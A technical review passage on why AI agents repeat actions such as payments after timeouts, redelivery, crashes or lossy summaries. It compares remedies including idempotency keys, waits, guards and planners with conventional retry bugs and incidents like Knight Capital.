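A guard also needs information about each tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a developer mark whether a tool is safe to repeat. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found that 59% had no safety annotations. Even a full set of these annotations doesn't include which query would confirm that an action went through, or how far that query's results lag.

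No program on the agent's side could have solved the whole problem. Redelivery limited Li's software to 87% exactly-once success, even when it had access to requests in progress.

### Advice about the next step

More specific advice can help weaker models. Zhu and colleagues wrote a planner that keeps a list of every hidden outcome still consistent with the replies so far, and uses it to recommend whether to check, wait, retry, undo something or hand the task to a person. A separate safety layer blocks any action that could cause a new duplicate or another specified violation under any of those outcomes.

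An October 2026 test compared two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, with and without the recommendations on 29 simulated situations per model. The models had the same evidence and safety layer in both conditions. The recommendations raised the number of tasks completed with proof of a safe result from 9 to 30 out of 58, and reduced the number of unsafe proposals that the safety layer blocked from 317 to 123.

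The planner's search may not have been necessary. In another test without language models, the planner completed 28 of 37 situations, as many as two sets of fixed rules did. It took a total of 9.5 seconds to choose actions, while one of the rule sets took 0.14 seconds. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice based on those rules would help models as much. Since the 29 situations come from the same 37, a developer might do better to use fixed rules for recovery instead of the model.

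The planner also starts with a list of possible outcomes and delays for each request, which a business connecting an agent to somebody else's payment service would rarely have.

### Waiting for slow requests

Waiting before a retry addresses requests that take effect late and lists that are slow to show the effect. Li tested software that holds back an identical retry for a chosen time plus the list's documented lag. It then checks for the original request's effect and sends the retry only if the effect is missing. The software counts the wait from when the agent sent the original request, which avoids the mistake of agents that counted from when the error arrived.

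The table compares requests that always take 90 seconds with requests that take anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours. Times are averages per episode in simulated minutes.

| Remedy | Success, 90-second delay (%) | Time (min) | Success, variable delay (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 2.9 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Wait 60 seconds | 43 | 3.2 | 42 | 2.9 |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99 | 3.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
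| Wait 5 minutes | 99 | 6.2 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71 | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys on every action, with the guard | 93 | 1.5 | 94 | 1.5 |

With a fixed delay, a wait of 120 seconds did better than keys and added less than a minute to the average episode. With variable delays, even an hour was not enough. Li drew these delays so that the chance of a request finishing within d seconds is

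P(d) = ln(d / 40) / ln(7,200 / 40), for d between 40 and 7,200.

Doubling the wait therefore always covers about another 13% of requests (ln 2 / ln 180). That gain takes one extra minute when the wait goes from one minute to two, but thirty extra minutes when it goes from half an hour to an hour.

A wait of just over two hours would have covered every request in this test, because none of Li's delays was longer. With a real service, waiting works only if the service publishes a maximum delay, and even then it doesn't prevent redelivery.

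### A key on every action

Li proves that keys can resolve all of these cases if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original result when the key arrives again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. Because the agent keeps trying and every attempt carries the same key, the request takes effect exactly once.

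In the normal version of LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. Li suspects that many real services offer even fewer. When Li changed the sandbox so that all eleven accepted keys, the four models attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Normal services (%) | Normal services with guard (%) | Keys on every action (%) | Keys on every action with guard (%) |
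|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Misleading server error | 21 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Late commit | 61 | 68 | 9 | 7 |
| Half-finished batch | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 74 | 7 | 0 |

Exactly-once success reached 99% when the guard attached keys automatically. The remaining duplicates came from late commits, and Li traces them to missing or changed keys.

Keys also worked in different harnesses. In each of four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol had a duplicate rate of 35% to 37% with the normal services and 0% when every action accepted a key.

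Keys save the agent time, but the service has to store them with their results and recognize them when the agent sends them again. Agents also need a reason to send them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a gap in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents. The protocol's ordinary web interface requires a key for any operation that changes a checkout, but its MCP version makes the key optional. An agent can therefore complete a purchase through MCP with a valid request that has no protection against duplication if it is retried.

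### When a key fails

An agent that correctly reuses the key from its first request still loses protection against duplicates once the service deletes the key. Services differ widely in how long they keep keys. The billing company Chargebee gives a window of 30 minutes in its developer guide, *Idempotent requests*. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* lists at least 24 hours for the first version of its API and 30 days for the second.

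If an agent pays an invoice on Friday evening, crashes before saving the result and resumes on Monday morning, reusing the original key may no longer prevent a second payment under the 24-hour rule. Stripe advises developers not to retry after that period, even with a new key, and to find out what happened to the original request instead.

The risk of expiry is easy to miss because the relevant times are in different places. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* gives a formula for conventional payment software that replays recent work after a crash. Leaving out smaller terms, the longest gap between two attempts is roughly

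time since the last save + outage + restart + time to clear the backlog.

In the paper's example, the software saves every minute, may stay down for 45 minutes and takes 30 seconds to restart. Clearing the backlog takes about as long as the outage and restart together, so the gap is

1 + 45 + 0.5 + 45.5 = 92 minutes.

A 24-hour key easily covers this, but a 30-minute key does not. The problem was confirmed in the paper's test, where a payment process was killed just after a charge and restarted once the key had expired. The process resent the order with the same key, and the test provider charged for it again. A provider that never deleted keys did not charge a second time. Short tests would miss most of these defects. Simulating a five-minute outage revealed only 15% of them, and finding them all took 12 hours.

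A key can also fail while the service still has it. Retinraj describes a service that compares each new request only with completed ones:

1. The first payment request arrives. No completed payment has its key, so the service accepts it but processes it slowly.
2. The agent times out and sends the request again with the same key. The service still finds no completed payment, so it pays the supplier.
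3. The service finishes the first request without checking the key again, and the supplier receives a second payment.

The service can prevent this by reserving the key as soon as the first request arrives. Retinraj took the six retries that OpenAI models had attempted while a request was in progress and replayed them against the weaker service. Reusing the original key led to a duplicate in all six. His safeguard, which waits for the status query to return "absent", blocked them all as long as the query was accurate.

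Stripe and Chargebee both document that a retry gets a conflict error if it arrives while another request with the same key is still running. An agent that gets this error should wait, because retrying with a new key could start a second payment.

Saved errors can also lead an agent to change the key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its interface stores even an HTTP 500 error and returns it whenever the same key arrives, so an agent could keep receiving the error even if the original payment went through. Stripe warns against using a new key until the caller has established what happened to the original request. Chargebee stores such errors too, but its guide suggests using a new key if the caller still wants the request processed. An agent that did this without checking whether the first payment went through could pay twice.

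*Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) compared retrying with the original key to checking for the earlier refund and never resending it. The tests used scripted refunds with no language model. Each method went through the same 42 scenarios on LangGraph and Temporal, and the results were identical on both platforms. Retrying with the original key issued too many refunds in nine scenarios. In all nine, the service either didn't recognize keys or no longer had them stored. Checking without resending produced no duplicates but left six outcomes unknown. If a request never ran, this method would also leave the customer without a refund until someone intervened.

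### Actions the agent has forgotten

Neither these tests nor Xu's crash trials cover an agent that loses the record of a finished action when its history is summarized. Li notes that harnesses that summarize differently may behave differently.

The checks described above could easily miss a repeat payment that an agent makes because it has forgotten the first. An ambiguous response triggers both Li's check and the wrapper that Mansoor and colleagues built. If the agent paid an invoice, received a clear confirmation and then lost it when its context was summarized, neither would run.

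A key could stop the second payment, but only if the agent or harness can supply the same key again. "Invoice-1182-payment" can be rebuilt from the task because the invoice number is still available after the summary. A random key is lost unless the harness saved it elsewhere. Stripe suggests either random keys or keys based on something like a shopping cart's ID, and tells developers to save the key if their program may retry after a restart. For an agent that may lose its history, a key based on the invoice is safer.

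The derived key must also differ each time the user intends to repeat an action. A key for a payment reminder needs the month as well as the customer's name, or the service will treat December's reminder as a repeat of November's. A retry must also reach the service before the key expires, so a 30-minute window offers little protection to an agent that works for hours between summaries. If a service doesn't accept keys, as with LIMBO's email service, the harness must keep its own list of finished work outside the prompt.

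## How do these causes differ from retry bugs in conventional software?

Software was repeating payments by mistake long before AI agents existed. Most of the faults that lead agents to repeat actions are old, and so are the main remedies. The newer part is how an agent decides to act again. Its model decides by reading text, while a conventional program follows a rule in its code.

### What engineers knew in the 1980s

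*Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network* (Spector, 1982) sorts requests between computers into four classes by what happens when messages get lost or a machine crashes. The table applies these classes to a single payment.

| Class | Payments if messages get lost | Payments if the payment service also crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| At-least-once | 1 or more | 0 or more |
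| Only-once, type 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Only-once, type 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that keeps resending a payment without an idempotency key until it gets an answer belongs to the at-least-once class. Engineers now usually call type 1 "at-most-once", because a crash can leave the supplier unpaid but never paid twice. Type 2 needs storage that survives a crash. Even then, if the requesting program crashes and never restarts, the payment goes through but the program never receives the result. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint made before a payment similarly has no record of the result.

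Two years later, Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* described a system at Xerox that let a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if it were local. If the call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the program got an error, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the program couldn't tell which. Similarly, an agent that reads "request timed out" after trying to pay an invoice can't tell whether the payment went through.

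The Xerox system also had an early form of the idempotency key. Each call carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the process and a sequence number. The server stored the latest number from each process and discarded any call whose number wasn't higher. The server could delete this record after about five minutes without activity, so the protection against duplicates expired, as it does with modern keys.

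Unlike most agents, Birrell and Nelson's system set no time limit on a call. The calling computer sent regular probes and kept waiting as long as the other machine answered them, so it never gave up on a request just because it was slow. An agent with a thirty-second limit does give up, and the request can still commit afterwards. But without a limit, a program could wait forever for a procedure stuck in a loop.

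Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why a network can't catch every duplicate. It can discard copies it made itself, but when an application repeats a request, the second one looks like a new message. Their example is a person who gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. They say the same of a program that restarts a transaction because the other side seems to have crashed, when the reply is only late.

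An agent that writes a second payment call is much like that puzzled user.

### Large repeats without a language model

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank sent out £130 million in duplicate payments. Harty (2021), in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*, reports that 75,000 payments, averaging about £1,700, went to people and companies that worked with 2,000 of the bank's business customers. The money came from Santander's own reserves, and the bank had to ask the recipients and their banks to return it. Santander blamed a scheduling issue, and nothing in the report suggests a lost reply, so the case is better evidence of how many recipients duplicate payments can reach than of how retries go wrong.

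A failure at KfW, a German state-owned bank, looks more like a retry. KfW says that on February 20, 2017, a configuration mistake by an experienced programmer led it to pay four banks several times. According to Finextra's *Germany's KfW Bank explains $5.4 billion funds transfer lash up*, a disconnect between the bank's software and its interface to Swift, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions, made the payments repeat automatically. Perhaps the software never received its confirmations and kept trying, but neither account gives that detail. The four banks returned the money at once.

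The trading firm Knight Capital lost track of finished work, which is the conventional failure closest to a bad summary. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, traces how it happened:

1. An old part of the firm's order router split each customer order into smaller ones. It counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was complete.
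2. Knight stopped using this function in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the old function again.
3. In 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.
4. On August 1, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending smaller orders because it no longer counted completed trades.

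Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received this information. An agent can fail in the same way when the harness has the full transcript on disk, including the payment, but the model has only a summary that omits the payment.

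No recorded agent incident comes close to these amounts. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that waits for a model before each call would take seconds per call. An agent that writes its own programs, like those tested in AppWorld, could make payments in a loop much faster.

### When the service matters more than the model

Li's results support the view that the problem mostly predates agents. Li fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an episode will contain a duplicate from the tool contract, the type of fault and the language model. He then used Shapley values to divide the explained variation among these factors. A factor's Shapley value is the amount of explained variation it adds, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added.

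| Factor | Faults a check can settle (%) | Faults a check cannot settle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contract | 30 | 81 |
| Type of fault | 18 | 10 |
| Language model | 53 | 8 |

After a late commit or a redelivery, whether the service accepts idempotency keys matters far more than which model the agent uses. A conventional program would face the same limit, however well written.

These percentages depend on what Li chose to compare, and they are not shares of the duplicates themselves. The table's analysis covers eight models of very different quality. In a separate experiment with only strong models, the language model's share for faults a check can settle was 39%, slightly below the contract's 42%. If all models improved to the same level, the model's share would fall to zero, even if each still made some mistakes.

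Li also added the split between the two groups of faults after planning the study, so it is exploratory. In the planned analysis, which combined all the faults, the contract accounted for 36% of the explained variation, the type of fault for 56% and the model for 9%. The split is still useful because the combined figures don't show how much the model matters when checking can help.

The harness made little difference to the duplicate rate. Li gave the same faults to three harnesses and a minimal agent loop, and the duplicate rates were 27% for GitHub Copilot CLI, 29% for Hermes, 30% for Codex CLI and 26% for the minimal loop. Li had predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variation, but its share was 3% for faults a check can settle and 0% for the others. Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens per episode and the minimal loop about 12,000, yet Codex CLI's duplicate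 rate was no lower.

This comparison probably understates how much harnesses can differ. Li gave them all the same opening instructions and limited them to the sandbox's tools where possible. Every episode started with no saved memory or session, so the experiment didn't test differences in how harnesses resume a session. It also wasn't designed to test how they summarize a long history.

### When the model matters more than the service

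The model's 53% share for faults that a check can settle is the better evidence that agents have added a new cause of duplicates. Two agents with the same tools can receive the same error, and one will pay twice because its model didn't check whether the first payment had gone through.

Poor decisions about retries also cause bugs in conventional software. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 retry bugs in eight widely used Java systems. Of the bugs, 36% concerned whether to retry, 33% when and how often, and 31% how to retry without damaging anything. Nine of the 70 came from retrying an error that a retry could not fix.

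One of those systems, Hadoop, had a rule against retrying when a user lacked permission, but some of its code wrapped the permission error inside a more general one that did trigger a retry. Another system, Hive, treated a canceled task as a failed one and put it back in the queue. In both cases the software misclassified an error, which agents also do.

An agent's misreading of a server error is harder to fix permanently than a retry bug in conventional software. Hadoop's developers fixed their bug by adding a few lines of code to look inside the general error, and the program has followed the new rule ever since. A developer whose agent misreads a server error has no equivalent code to change. New instructions or a different model may make the mistake less common, but the developer can't be sure it won't happen again.

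Testing is harder for the same reason. Developers added a regression test, which checks that an old bug hasn't returned, for 42 of the 70 bugs. With an agent, one successful run proves little. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A developer needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens 5% of the time. At 0.5%, the frontier models' duplicate rate after a lost acknowledgement, the developer needs about 600 runs.

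Conventional software can also behave differently from one run to the next, for example when two processes finish in a different order. But LIMBO fixes the fault, the timing and the state of every service, and the agents still varied. Of 868 pairs of runs of the same situation, 96% ended the same way, either both with a duplicate or both without, partly because the model has almost no influence on faults like redelivery. In the remaining pairs, roughly 35, the same model caused a duplicate in one run and avoided it in the other.

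Developers will find it harder to predict the effect of a change in wording than the effect of a change in code. Li's two paraphrases of the standing instructions produced duplicate rates of 21% and 22%, compared with 22% for the original. But removing the sentence about acting exactly once nearly doubled the rate for faults where a check can show whether the action went through, and Luna's choices in RetryBench changed with the name of a useless key.

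Conventional retry code is often messy, though. None of the 70 bugs involved a dedicated retry function, and 45% were in code that didn't use a simple loop. Stoica and colleagues used GPT-4 to help find such code, because names and comments often identified it better than its structure did. They also found that ordinary unit tests almost never trigger retries, because the necessary errors rarely occur in them.

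Written rules can become outdated too. HBase, a database, relied on another program that began to return a new kind of temporary error, and for more than a year it didn't retry requests that failed with that error. A model might have handled the error better, because it can read an error message that no programmer anticipated.

### A conventional bug inside the agent

The model is most clearly not at fault when a mistake in ordinary code causes the duplicate. For example, a client library that automatically retries timed-out requests can repeat a payment before the model reads any result.

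Li tested a layer that made at most three such retries, waiting longer before each one, and a more cautious layer that retried only after rate limits and brief unavailability. For episodes with a fault, the table shows how often the agent finished the task without a duplicate.

| Model | No automatic retries (%) | Cautious retries (%) | Retries after timeouts and server errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
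| GPT-6 Sol | 79 | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 77 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 74 | 51 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59 | 59 | 48 |

The less cautious layer cut average success from 72% to 50% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 20 percentage points to 3. A company that pays for a more careful model gets little benefit if a library has already repeated the request.

A developer who looked only at speed, token use and completed tasks would overlook the damage and consider these retries an improvement. With them, the average episode took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7 and used 10,800 tokens instead of 15,500. All four models still completed every required action in about 100% of episodes, because extra payments don't count against that measure.

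A frontier model that receives the timeout itself avoids nearly all duplicates from lost replies, because it checks whether the first request went through before retrying. A conventional client could do the same, but a developer would have to program a check for each kind of action, while the model can usually pick a suitable query from its list of tools. The frontier models also attached an idempotency key in 98% of episodes where the service accepted one, although their instructions didn't ask for it. The two weaker models did so in 85%.

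This advantage disappears after a late commit, when the model's retry is no safer than the library's.

### Comparing the causes one by one

The table compares each cause with its nearest conventional equivalent. "As a rate" means that testers can estimate how often the model repeats the action, but can't tell from one run whether it will.

| Cause | What decides to repeat | Identical repeat? | Reproducible in a test? | Who can fix it | Nearest conventional equivalent | Difference |
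|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client retry after a lost reply | Client library | Yes | Yes | Harness developer or service | The same bug | None |
| Redelivery | Network or queue | Yes | Yes | Service, by accepting keys | The same fault | None |
| Late commit | Usually the model, after an empty check | Not always | The fault, yes; the model's choice, as a rate | Service, with keys or a time limit | The same fault | Degree |
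| Misread error | Model | Not always | As a rate | Model company or harness developer | A wrong retry rule | Degree |
| Call repeated after a restart | Framework or model | Usually, if the framework resends it | The crash, yes; the model's choice, as a rate | Framework developer or service | A crash before the program saves a result | Degree |
| Reworded request or new key | Model | No | As a rate | Harness developer | A user who submits a request again | Degree |
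| Record lost in a summary | Model, from an incomplete history | Not always | As a rate | Harness developer | A lost or corrupt log | Kind |

Misread errors differ only in degree, because both a model and a written rule can mistake a finished action for a failed one. A read-back or an idempotency key prevents the second payment in either case. A model makes the mistake less consistently, so it is harder to find but doesn't affect every payment.

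Restarts also have close precedents. Spark, one of the systems Stoica and colleagues studied, starts a new copy of a task that seems to have stopped responding. In one bug, the old copy was still running, and both copies updated the same record, which left jobs stuck. An agent can cause similar trouble when an impatient user restarts it. The difference is that the agent may write a new call with a new reference number, as the restored agent did in Zheng and colleagues' simulated bank.

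Requests that agents reword when they retry are a harder case, because a service that has only received requests from programs may never have had to recognize a retry with different text. Shops that take orders by phone or email have always had this problem, since people repeat requests in their own words and the shop has to work out whether a second order was intentional.

A database shortens its log by following exact rules about which entries it can safely delete, whereas a model writing a summary decides what to leave out by predicting what will matter later. The database can also use a checksum to detect damage to the remaining entries. A checksum can't detect that a summary omits the $480 payment, because the text itself isn't damaged.

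An agent can also ignore a correct record, as the JetBrains case showed. Conventional software can do the same, as Knight's router did, but an investigator could trace that failure to a missing connection in the code, while the JetBrains engineer had only a plausible explanation.

These causes differ from conventional retry bugs only when the harness relies on the model to track which actions are complete. If the harness stores each payment in a database and refuses to pay the same invoice twice, a poor summary can still waste the agent's time, but it can't cause a second payment through that tool. The remaining risks also exist in conventional software, such as a crash before the harness saves the payment.
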